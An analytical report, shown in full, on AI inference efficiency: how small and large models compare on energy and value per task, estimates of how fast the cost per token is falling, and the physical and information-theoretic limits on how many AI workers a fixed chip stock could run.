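Gemma 4 31B delivered 56% of GLM 5.2's net value with 23% of the energy, or 2.5 times as much value per joule. Most of the energy saving came from finishing in a third of the time. Qwen3.6-27B has fewer parameters than Gemma, yet it took the longest and used the most energy of all five models. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to how much time and energy it needs to complete a task.

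On a fixed chip stock, value per chip-hour matters more than value per joule, and Gemma's lead over GLM shrinks to less than 10% by that measure. Even this comparison doesn't use equal hardware, because GLM ran on H200s, which have more memory than the H100s that ran the other models.

The test may also have disadvantaged the smaller models by spreading each over eight chips. Zeinali and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B produced nearly the same value on a single H100 as on eight chips, and that the eight-chip version was only 22% faster. Eight separate copies, one per chip, would therefore do about six times as much work as one copy spread over all eight. That would raise Qwen's net value per chip-hour to more than twice GLM's. But GLM would also gain from larger batches. Each server in this test handled only 20 requests at a time, while DeepSeek's servers handle about 700 users. It is unclear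 from these results which model would do more work on a well-run system.

Zeinali and colleagues don't report which of the five models were distilled. Google has used distillation for earlier Gemma models, including Gemma-2-9B, so it may have done the same for Gemma 4 31B. Without confirmation, the results are evidence about smaller models in general and can't show how much distillation contributed.

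GLM's advantage over human experts shrank when the experts also used AI. Its net value per joule fell by 70%, from $168 to $50 per megajoule, and the time it saved per joule fell by 65%. GLM matched or beat the work of experts using AI about half as often as that of experts without it. Each success was also worth less, because experts using AI took 23% less time. The headline figures therefore overstate the value of replacing people who already use AI. Zeinali and colleagues made this comparison only for GLM, so it is unclear whether Gemma would lose more.

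All these values depend on the judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Human experts reviewed 32 of its decisions on GLM's work and agreed with 23, or 72%. If the judge and the experts had each approved outputs at random at GLM's weighted success rate of about 58%, they would have agreed about half the time. With so few comparisons, the true rate of agreement could be from a little over 50% to about 85%. Two other AI judges agreed with 76% and 79% of Gemini's decisions on whether GLM had succeeded.

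A bias in the judge towards one model would distort the comparison more than random errors would. Google makes both the judge and Gemma, and the human experts checked only GLM's outputs, so their review can't rule out that the judge is biased towards Gemma's style. A machine judge might also give a high score to a report that looks professional but contains errors an expert would notice.

### A workforce of small and large models

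The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases, such as complex reasoning or safety-critical decisions. How much this saves depends on how often the small model fails and how much work it takes to detect those failures.

In a hypothetical example, a large model uses 10 units of chip time per task, a small model uses 1, and checking the small model's work uses another 0.5. The small model attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 200, which the large model then completes. The small model uses 1,000 units, checking uses 500 and the large model uses 2,000, for a total of 3,500. The large model alone would have used 10,000, so the same chips can do about 2.9 times as much work.

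The saving disappears at this failure rate:

**break-even failure rate = 1 − small model's cost − cost of checking**

Both amounts are shares of the compute the large model would use on the task. In the example, the break-even rate is 1 − 0.1 − 0.05, or 85%. If checking took 3 units instead of 0.5, perhaps because the large model had to examine the work in detail, the rate would fall to 60%.

Checks also make mistakes. Suppose the check catches only 90% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of good work. At a 20% failure rate, the large model receives 260 tasks instead of 200, and 20 failures slip through. The total rises to 4,100 units. If someone later finds the 20 missed failures and the large model redoes them, the total reaches 4,300, still less than half the chip time the large model would use alone. The break-even failure rate falls only slightly, to 83%. But if a missed failure does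 serious damage before anyone finds it, that can easily outweigh the saving in chip time.

The results for Gemma and GLM are much less favourable. Gemma's success rate isn't published, but if its successes were worth as much on average as GLM's, it succeeded on about 32% of tasks. Gemma costs 45% as much as GLM in chip rental, so trying Gemma first and passing the other 68% of tasks to GLM would cost 0.45 + 0.68 = 1.13 times as much as using GLM alone, even if checking were free. It would use 9% less energy, before counting the energy used for checking. It would also probably complete some tasks that GLM alone would fail.

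Choosing the right model in advance avoids paying for failed attempts. If an operator could predict perfectly which tasks Gemma would complete, and sent only the rest to GLM, the rental cost would fall to 82% of the cost of using GLM for every task. Belcak and colleagues propose a practical version, in which the operator groups an agent's past requests by type and trains a small model for each common type.

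A 2.9-fold gain would raise the baseline for the GB200 and GB300 racks from 65–650 million worker-equivalents to 190 million–1.9 billion. That would require a model that can complete 80% of the tasks Kimi K2.6 can do, using a tenth of the chip time per task. If it used as many tokens as Kimi K2.6, it could have only about 3 billion active parameters. Gemma 4 31B has ten times as many parameters and earned only 56% of GLM 5.2's net value.

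## How fast inference efficiency has improved, and what would continue without new chips

Small models, compact caches and 4-bit weights all reduce the chip time needed for an answer of a given quality. AI companies rarely publish how much chip time they use, so most estimates of overall progress rely on prices. If providers compete, the price of a token should stay close to the cost of producing it. A researcher can therefore choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest way to reach it at each date, and measure how fast the price falls. That fall has several causes:

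**yearly fall in price = efficiency gain × hardware gain × fall in profit margins**

If efficiency tripled in a year and chips did 1.3 times as much work per dollar, the price of reaching the same score would fall by a factor of 3.9 at constant margins. With a fixed chip stock, only the efficiency gain would add workers.

### From 900-fold to threefold

The fastest estimated price declines come from Epoch AI, which tracked the cheapest model scoring above various thresholds on six benchmarks. Prices per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Some of these rates rest on very little data. The 400-fold rate for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, is annualized from a 33-fold fall across four prices in less than eight months. That rate dropped to 200-fold when Epoch AI accounted for the number of tokens each model used.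 The estimates exclude reasoning models and don't separate the effects of hardware or margins.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that the earlier price data are probably unusually vulnerable to models trained to do well on benchmarks. It puts the overall decline in price at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, because each token cost nearly three times as much.

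Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which includes any extra tokens that newer models use. They took each model's lowest price from archived copies of the website Artificial Analysis, from April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied it by token counts from Epoch AI. This gave them 138 data points for GPQA Diamond but only 21 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. They fitted this formula to each benchmark:

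**log(cost) = a + b × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × time**

The b term accounts for better models costing more, so c measures how fast the cost of a fixed score changes. The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The table gives the yearly fall in cost, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | All models | Open models | Open models, hardware gains removed |
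|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32) | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first column as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price a year. The second column covers open models, which any company can serve. That should keep margins thin, so this column removes much of the effect of growing competition. The last column removes hardware gains and leaves an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues made this adjustment by multiplying by 0.7, but the study they cite reports 30% more performance per dollar each year, which implies dividing by 1.3. That would leave about 3.5-fold.

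Even threefold may be too high, for two reasons. First, the result depends heavily on which models are included. Across all open models, the cost of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4, before any adjustment for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were pursuing other goals, such as speed. But excluding every model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one would make costs appear to fall faster. Second, hardware may have contributed more than 30% a year. For long agent requests, one GB300 can do the work of eight H200s, so providers that moved to Blackwell chips in 2025 could have cut prices without improving their models or software.

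The rate also varies with quality. The cost of reaching a given GPQA score fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. But the cost of running the record-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because record-holders were larger or reasoned for longer. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, GPQA scores improved about half as fast as they did overall. Efficiency gains let operators run more workers only if they aren't used to produce better answers instead.

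### Other estimates

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues earlier estimated the gain at 3- to 10-fold a year. They compared mid-2025 prices for old and new models, all running on current hardware, so they didn't need to adjust for hardware differences. But they used prices per token, so their estimate doesn't account for any growth in tokens per answer. Input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices, which would help agents that read much more than they write.

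| Estimate | Yearly gain | Counts tokens per answer | Removes hardware gains | Limits effect of margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, prices per token | 9–900× | No | No | No |
| Epoch AI, rough trend | 5–10× | Yes | No | No |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mid-2025 prices | 3–10× | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gundlach and colleagues, benchmark costs | about 3× | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Energy measurements are not affected by margins. Gundlach and colleagues cite *Intelligence per Watt* for a 3.1-fold efficiency gain between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant. They describe this as similar to their own result, but it is only about 1.8-fold a year. *Intelligence per Watt* covered models small enough to run on people's own devices, so large data centres may have improved at a different rate.

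Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, so they fall 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Du tracks prices within each tier rather than the price of reaching a fixed score, so these rates understate the gain at constant quality if the models in each tier also improved.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into an improvement rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. It gives half the weight to the GPQA result for open models and half to three studies of training, which are only indirect evidence about inference efficiency. Taken together, the estimates make threefold a year a reasonable approximation of recent progress, though rates below twofold remain plausible.

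### Why separate gains don't multiply

Multiplying the gains from individual techniques can produce a badly wrong forecast when the techniques relieve the same bottleneck. Suppose eight H100s serve Llama-3-70B to 64 users with 8,000 tokens of context each. At every step, the chips read 140 gigabytes of weights and 168 gigabytes of caches, which takes 11.5 milliseconds at their rated speed. The arithmetic takes only 1.3 milliseconds, so memory reads are the bottleneck.

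The operator could store the weights at 4.5 bits each, shrink the caches to a quarter of their size, and draft four tokens per pass with an 80% acceptance rate. The table ignores drafting time.

| Change | Memory time per pass | Arithmetic per pass | Tokens per pass, each user | Time per token | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 ms | 1.3 ms | 1 | 11.5 ms | – |
| Smaller weights | 7.7 ms | 1.3 ms | 1 | 7.7 ms | 1.5× |
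| Smaller caches | 6.8 ms | 1.3 ms | 1 | 6.8 ms | 1.7× |
| Drafting | 11.5 ms | 6.5 ms | 3.36 | 3.4 ms | 3.4× |
| Smaller weights and caches | 3.0 ms | 1.3 ms | 1 | 3.0 ms | 3.8× |
| All three | 3.0 ms | 6.5 ms | 3.36 | 1.9 ms | 5.9× |

Multiplying the three separate gains gives about 8.5, but the combined gain is 5.9. Shrinking the weights and caches together gains more than the product of their separate gains, because shrinking one makes the other a larger share of the remaining memory traffic. Drafting then adds only a factor of 1.6, because the arithmetic for checking four drafted tokens takes longer than reading from memory. At that point, further savings in memory traffic don't help. Drafting two tokens instead of four would raise the combined gain to about 7.2.

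Processing the input reduces the gain much further. If each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000, prefill for all 64 users takes about 9.7 seconds of arithmetic. Decode takes 11.5 seconds without the three changes and 1.9 seconds with them. If the chips finish prefill before starting decode, the total falls from 21.2 seconds to 11.6, a 1.8-fold gain. A server that overlaps the two stages needs only about 11.5 seconds even without the changes. Its chips spend 11 of those seconds on arithmetic that the changes don't remove, so the changes would save at most about 4%.

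By contrast, gains that reduce the arithmetic itself can multiply together. A model with half the active parameters that also processes half as many tokens per task needs roughly a quarter of the arithmetic per task. Price-based estimates avoid these complications because they measure the combined effect of all the techniques.

### What would continue if frontier training stopped

Some gains can happen only once. After cutting weights from 16 bits to 4, an operator can repeat the fourfold reduction only by storing each weight in a single bit. The baseline of 65 million to 650 million worker-equivalents already assumes 4-bit weights, a sparse model, speculative decoding and full batches. The price falls of 2024 and 2025 probably came partly from adopting some of these techniques, so efficiency on the same racks would be unlikely to keep improving at the same rate.

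Developers could still improve serving software and build new drafters without a new main model. Sparser models, compact caches and new distilled students require training, but this would use a small share of the chip stock. Training a model with 16 billion active parameters on 45 trillion tokens takes about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a year on one GB200 rack running at 40% of its 8-bit speed. A hundred such runs a year would occupy about 0.2% of the 48,000 racks in the baseline. Experiments, failed runs and generating text from teacher models could multiply the compute needed many times over, but developers could probably continue this work after frontier training ended.

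Other savings, such as those from training small models for longer, depend on growing training compute. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. With a fixed training budget, these savings would eventually run out. Distillation has a related limit, because developers would stop producing better teacher models.

Figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) allow a rough estimate of how much a freeze would slow progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and that training algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these raise effective training compute, the amount developers would have needed for the same result with the old algorithms, by more than tenfold a year. They suggest that inference costs fall about as fast.

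One of their own notes implies a much slower fall. The compute for a training run is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and it is most efficient to increase both in proportion. If algorithms become four times as efficient, a developer can reach the old quality with half the parameters and half the data, and the model costs half as much to run. By this rule, inference efficiency grows with the square root of effective training compute, so a tenfold yearly increase cuts running costs about 3.2-fold a year, close to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. If training compute stopped growing but algorithms still improved threefold a year, running costs would fall only 1.7-fold a year.

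Algorithmic progress might slow too. Tadepalli cites a study that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023. In that study, all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If training runs stopped growing, developers would keep their existing gains from those changes but could no longer increase them by training larger models.

### Five years on a frozen stock

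The table shows the baseline projected at 1.5-fold, 3-fold and 7-fold a year, a range based on the confidence interval for open models on GPQA (1.5 to 6.8). The last column shows the five-year multiple if hardware capacity also grew 2.5-fold a year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Workers after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Five-year multiple | Multiple with growing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
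| 1.5× | 98–980 million | 220 million–2.2 billion | 490 million–4.9 billion | 7.6× | 740× |
| 3× | 195 million–2 billion | 1.8–18 billion | 16–160 billion | 243× | 24,000× |
| 7× | 455 million–4.6 billion | 22–220 billion | 1.1–11 trillion | 16,800× | 1.6 million× |

This arithmetic depends on each rate lasting five years, but Gundlach and colleagues' data cover 19 months. It also assumes that tokens per worker-day change only as part of the efficiency gain, and that the workers do only tasks Kimi K2.6 can already do.

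Comparing the last two columns within a row understates the effect of a freeze, because hardware growth also enables the larger training runs that make models cheaper to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse combine a tenfold efficiency gain with 2.5-fold growth in inference hardware to project 25 times as many AI workers each year. A freeze would reduce that to less than tenfold, because efficiency would also improve more slowly. If efficiency improves threefold a year with 2.5-fold hardware growth but only 1.5-fold a year under a freeze, the number of AI workers grows 24,000-fold over five years without a freeze and 7.6-fold with one.

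The higher rates soon imply implausibly small models. If all the savings came from reducing Kimi K2.6's 32 billion active parameters, five years of 1.5-fold annual gains would leave about 4.2 billion, which is conceivable. Threefold annual gains would leave 130 million, less than a tenth of the size of GPT-2. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe that 2019 model as producing grammatical but essentially meaningless text. Sevenfold annual gains would leave 2 million. Using fewer tokens per task could provide some of the savings, but in the faster scenarios it would have to provide most of them.

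Efficiency growth seems more likely to slow than to continue at any constant rate. If efficiency tripled in each of the first two years and then rose by a factor of 1.5 in each of the next three, the total gain would be about 30-fold, and the same racks could run 2 billion to 20 billion worker-equivalents. The faster early gains would come from developers adopting the best cache designs and distilling the existing frontier models.

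## Physical and information limits on the cost of a token

Even efficiency gains of 1.5-fold a year can't continue forever on the same chips. Operators of a fixed stock would reach the chips' rated speed before any other limit. Physics also sets a minimum energy for computation, but that mainly constrains future chips. Information theory limits how much a model of a given size can store and how accurately a few bits can represent a weight.

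### The ceiling on installed chips

Once an operator has chosen a model, a bit width and a type of request, the chip's peak arithmetic and memory speeds set its maximum output:

**maximum requests per second = the smaller of (arithmetic speed ÷ operations per request) and (memory speed ÷ bytes per request)**

Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack serving short requests to Kimi K2.6 could produce at most 610,000 to 640,000 tokens a second, and would realistically produce 400,000. Perfect serving software would therefore multiply output by only 1.5 to 1.6.

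Nearly all of that gap exists because the chips reach only 65% of their rated arithmetic speed. If the same is true for the 25,000-token requests behind the baseline, reaching 100% would raise the baseline from 65–650 million worker-equivalents to 100 million–1 billion. At the recent rate of about threefold a year, progress would produce the same gain in less than five months. Real software would gain less, since chips rarely reach their full rated speed even on large matrix multiplications.

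Memory-bound work may have more room for improvement, because the racks read memory at only 30% of the rated speed. When 1,000 users share a rack, an agent request with 128,000 tokens already cached takes about 34 milliseconds of the rack's time. At full memory speed and with no fixed delays, it would take just under 9 milliseconds, so output would rise almost fourfold. But chips spend some of the 34 milliseconds exchanging data, and faster memory reads wouldn't remove that time.

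Small models with few users can waste more. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) ran Qwen3-1.7B on Nvidia's B300, and with one user each token took 2.15 milliseconds. They attribute more than a millisecond of that to software and to fetching and decoding instructions. They estimate that hand-tuned serving software would roughly halve the time and energy per token.

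After these one-off gains, an operator can raise output only by changing the work the chips do, for example by using fewer active parameters, a smaller cache or shorter reasoning. The chips do not limit how far such changes can go.

### The minimum energy of a token

Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's bound. Before erasure, the bit can be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. Halving the number of possible states lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Releasing heat Q at temperature T adds Q ÷ T to their entropy, which gives:

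**Q ≥ kT ln 2**

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy per token of Qwen3 32B, which uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token, on one Nvidia B200. Chat answers took 0.151 joules per token with 512 requests in the batch. Reasoning answers took 0.312 joules per token, partly because their longer caches left room for only 128 requests. These figures cover only the AI chip, and AI chips account for 50–70% of a data centre's energy use.

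Kimi K2.6 also uses 32 billion parameters per token, but it stores a trillion and probably takes more energy. Chung and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model with 22 billion active parameters out of 235 billion used more energy per token than Qwen3 32B, because it needed more chips. A benchmark result for DeepSeek-V3 in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) comes to about 1.3 joules per token. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* that larger batches substantially narrow the energy gap between mixture-of-experts and dense models.

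At Landauer's bound, 0.312 joules could erase about 10²⁰ bits. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a similar ratio, 5 × 10¹⁹, between the energy of a token and its theoretical minimum. But that minimum is enough to erase only about 12 bits, so it seems to include the information in the output token but not the computation.

A fairer comparison counts the bits the arithmetic erases. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that a 4-bit operation needs at least 30 transistor switches. If each switch erases one bit, the 64 billion operations for a token need at least 5.5 billionths of a joule. The B200 used more than 50 million times as much. Reversible circuits could in principle go below this bound by not erasing bits, but conventional chips do erase them.

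### The limit for conventional chips

In a conventional chip, each switch turns almost all of the electrical energy stored in the transistor and its wires into heat. Reliable switching takes 10 to 100 times more energy than Landauer's bound. Ho and colleagues estimated ranges for the energy per switch, the number of switches, the length and capacitance of the wires, and the voltage. They drew random values from these ranges and reached a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way.

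An H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule at 16 bits. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so their limit corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 16 bits, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, the rate they cite for graphics chips, reaching the limit would take about 21 years.

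The table compares these limits with the measured energy of a reasoning token. The third row uses Manohararajah and Thangarasa's simulation of a modern 8-bit arithmetic circuit. None of the calculated figures includes attention.

| Energy for one token with 32 billion active parameters | Joules | How many times lower than measured |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's bound, 4-bit | 0.0000000055 | 57 million |
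| Estimated limit of conventional chips, 4-bit | 0.000014 | 23,000 |
| Arithmetic alone in a modern circuit, 8-bit | 0.0079 | 40 |
| Measured on a B200, 16-bit | 0.312 | 1 |

The factor of 23,000 is the product of three smaller factors: 207 from better chips, 16 from calculating in 4 bits instead of 16 bits, and about 7 because the B200 used more energy per operation than an H100 does at its rated peak.

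Moving data uses much of the energy. By Ho and colleagues' figures, reading a 16-bit weight from memory takes about 80 trillionths of a joule, roughly 270 times as much as the multiplication and addition that use it. For one user, a pass through a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 2.6 joules for reading weights and 0.01 for arithmetic. When 128 users share the pass, reading weights takes 0.02 joules per user. Adding each user's arithmetic brings this to about 0.03 joules, a tenth of the 0.312 joules that Chung and colleagues measured. The rest presumably goes to reading caches, moving data within the chip and keeping the chip powered while it waits.

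Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, fitted a formula that contains no separate term for arithmetic:

**energy per token = c + α × (weight bytes ÷ batch size) + β × cache bytes + P × time per token**

They fitted c, α, β and P for each combination of model and hardware, using three dense models. The formula predicted average energy in new tests to within 3.73%. The terms weren't measured separately, so the fitted values may include some of the energy used for arithmetic. The second term helps explain why batching saves so much energy. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), batching 64 requests instead of running 1 on an H100 cut the energy per output token by a factor of 43 to 47.

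These limits are more relevant to future chips than to a frozen stock, because engineers can't shorten the wires in a finished chip or move its memory closer to its arithmetic units. A freeze might rule out chips like the one Manohararajah and Thangarasa propose, which keeps a small model's weights and caches on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic. They estimate that it would use 690 times less energy per token than a B300 serving the same 12 users. The design comes from their own company and runs a model they developed for it, and nobody has built the chip yet.

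Electricity also costs little compared with the chips and the value of the work they do. Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run an H100 for five years would cost about $3,000, while the chip sold for $30,000. In the tests by Zeinali and colleagues, GLM 5.2 used 0.430 megajoules for an average professional task and produced work worth $74. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that energy costs a little over one cent. Installed chips already have a power supply, so energy would limit their output only if that supply shrank.

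### How much a parameter can remember

A model's size limits how many facts it can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies containing facts such as each person's birth date, university and employer. They generated the facts at random, so they could calculate the minimum number of bits needed to record them and estimate how many bits a model had stored. Models that had seen each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter and could use the facts to answer questions. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, more than their estimate for English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

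Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings of tokens instead, which no rule can predict. For example, 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 contain 704 bits. If the string can be compressed to 204 bits using a trained model's predictions, the model has memorised 500 bits. The total memorised across all strings levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, even when the models trained on more data.

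| What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Invented facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Invented facts, each seen 100 times | 1 |
| Invented facts, after rounding weights to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| Random strings, 16-bit weights | 3.5 |
| Random strings, 32-bit weights | 3.8 |
| Random labels | 0.8 |

The last row comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which warns that its figures are what models achieved in its tests, not upper bounds. The same caution applies to the other rows. The strict limit is the width of the weight, since a 4-bit weight can't hold more than 4 bits.

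Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding a model's weights to 8 bits left its capacity unchanged, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it by about two thirds. That could matter for the baseline, which assumes 4-bit weights. However, they rounded the weights after training, using GPTQ, and newer methods or training in 4 bits may preserve more capacity.

Even at 0.7 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model could hold 700 billion bits, 50 times the estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks. Real training is less favourable. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless text, models that had seen each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. Marking the useful text with its source raised that to half. Li also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100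 passes through the data.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, yet stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than dense models of the same total size. Kimi K2.6's weights fill only a small part of a GB200 rack's memory, so operators could keep a lot of knowledge in the model while reducing active parameters. The capacity limit matters more for small dense models, including many distilled ones.

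### How accurately a few bits can store a weight

Quantization has a theoretical limit of its own. The rate-distortion bound is the smallest average error that any code can achieve with a given number of bits. For independent weights that follow a bell curve, it is:

**smallest squared error = variance × 2^(−2 × bits per weight)**

Each extra bit therefore cuts the smallest possible error to a quarter. With a variance of 1, the bound at 2 bits is 1/16, or about 0.063. *QTIP* (Tseng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared several codes with this bound. The last column converts each code's extra error into the bits that a perfect code would save.

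| Code at 2 bits per weight | Squared error | Bits a perfect code would save |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight separately | 0.118 | 0.46 |
| Groups of 8 weights | 0.089 | 0.25 |
| Trellis code, 256 weights | 0.069 | 0.07 |
| Rate-distortion bound | 0.063 | 0 |

Coding more weights together uses bits more efficiently, but the list of possible combinations soon becomes too long. At 2 bits per weight, the list has 65,536 entries for 8 weights and would have 2⁵¹² for 256. A trellis code avoids the list, and the time to find the best sequence grows only in proportion to the number of weights. A perfect code would make a 2-bit file only about 3.5% smaller, so better codes for weights that follow a bell curve could save very little more space.

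Other improvements are still possible because the bound in the table treats errors in all weights as equally harmful. *WaterSIC* (2026) accounts for the inputs to each weight and describes a method that comes within 0.255 bits of the resulting limit, whereas GPTQ can be arbitrarily far from it. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* (2026) identifies rates of about 0.5 to 2 bits as one area where quantization could still improve.

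Developers can also adjust a model after quantizing it. *CurveTQ* (2026) cites evidence that at 2 bits this helps more than switching between any two codes. The bound doesn't limit these gains, because the adjusted weights only have to produce good predictions, not match the original weights. After switching to trellis codes, Kim reduced the gap between the 3-bit model's predictions and the original's by a further factor of 2.7 without changing the code, partly by giving more bits to the most sensitive parts of the model.

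### Reasoning and looking things up

None of these information limits sets a minimum size for a model that reasons well. A model needs separate capacity for each random fact it memorises, but it can apply one skill to any number of cases. Morris and colleagues give the example of 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number that a model doesn't need to memorise if it can multiply. The rate-distortion bound applies to copying a particular set of weights, and a smaller model with different weights might do the same job. No known theorem rules out replacing Kimi K2.6 with a model that has 130 million active parameters, so doubts about such a replacement rest on experience with small models.

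A model can also look facts up instead of storing them in its parameters, but it then has to read more input. Suppose a small model with 8 billion active parameters replaces one with 32 billion, which saves 48 billion operations per token. Each time the small model lacks a fact, it reads a 2,000-token passage, which takes 32 trillion operations. It saves that much over about 670 tokens of other work, so if it needs a new passage more often than that, the large model uses less arithmetic.

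## Why tokens per task rise as tokens get cheaper

A small model that keeps looking facts up can lose the chip time it saves. Other efficiency gains can disappear in a similar way if people respond to cheaper tokens by using more of them on each task, which economists call a rebound. If each chip produces e times as many tokens as before and a day's work takes r times as many, the number of workers a fixed chip stock can run changes by this factor:

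**change in workers = e ÷ r**

Suppose a group of chips runs 1,000 workers, and better software then triples its output of tokens.

| Tokens per chip (e) | Tokens per worker-day (r) | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.5× | 6,000 |
| 3× | 1.5× | 2,000 |
| 3× | 3× | 1,000 |
| 3× | 6× | 500 |

If tokens per chip tripled every year and tokens per worker-day doubled, the number of workers the chips could run would grow 1.5-fold a year. After five years the chips could run 7.6 times as many workers, compared with 243 times as many if tokens per worker-day had stayed constant.

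Longer tasks don't raise r by themselves, because r measures tokens relative to human working time. An agent that uses eight times as many tokens on an eight-hour job as on a one-hour job uses the same number per worker-day. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes the same distinction in terms of money, reserving "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more on AI relative to what a person would cost.

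Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency triples each year at constant quality. Their estimate already accounts for tokens per answer, so it corresponds to e ÷ r, and dividing it by r again would count those tokens twice. It doesn't account for people using cheaper tokens to get better answers than before.

### More uses, or more tokens for each use

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Cheaper tokens have the same effect. Suppose a company checks 1,000 invoices with 10,000 tokens each, and the price of tokens falls. If it starts checking 3,000 invoices, still with 10,000 tokens each, that is the ordinary Jevons effect, and r stays at 1. If it checks the same 1,000 invoices with 30,000 tokens each, r is 3. Total use triples in both cases,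 but on a fixed chip stock the extra invoices only increase competition for AI workers, while the extra tokens per invoice reduce the number of workers the chips can run.

Most published figures are totals, which can't separate growth in tokens per task from growth in the number of tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that token volume grew 25-fold in a single year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI's pricing power looks fragile* (2026), token prices have fallen more than 90% since 2023, while total spending has roughly doubled in a year.

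In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated demand in two ways. The first used published totals, with Google saying it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second and the newsletter Exponential View putting the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures had grown about tenfold in a year and probably include input tokens. The second method started from heavy users. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, while Meta's employees averaged about 1 million a day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily consumed 1 million to 25 million a day, they would together need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second.

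The upper estimate is probably far too high for today because it is based on a spending limit rather than typical use. But the growth rate matters more than the starting point. With 25,000 tokens of input per request, the world's GB200 and GB300 racks can produce about 6 billion output tokens a second. If demand kept growing tenfold a year and efficiency did not improve, demand would exceed that output in two months starting from the upper estimate, or in 18 months starting from the lower one. Adding all the world's other chips would delay this by at most five months.

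### What the extra tokens buy

Models can solve more problems by reasoning for longer, but the computation required rises steeply. OpenAI's published results for o1, its first reasoning model, show that 100 times as much computation per answer raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%. The model solved four times as many problems, so each correct answer took 25 times as much computation. Anyone who wanted the most correct answers from a fixed amount of computation, and could recognise them, would do better to try more problems with short reasoning, although this would leave the harder problems unsolved.

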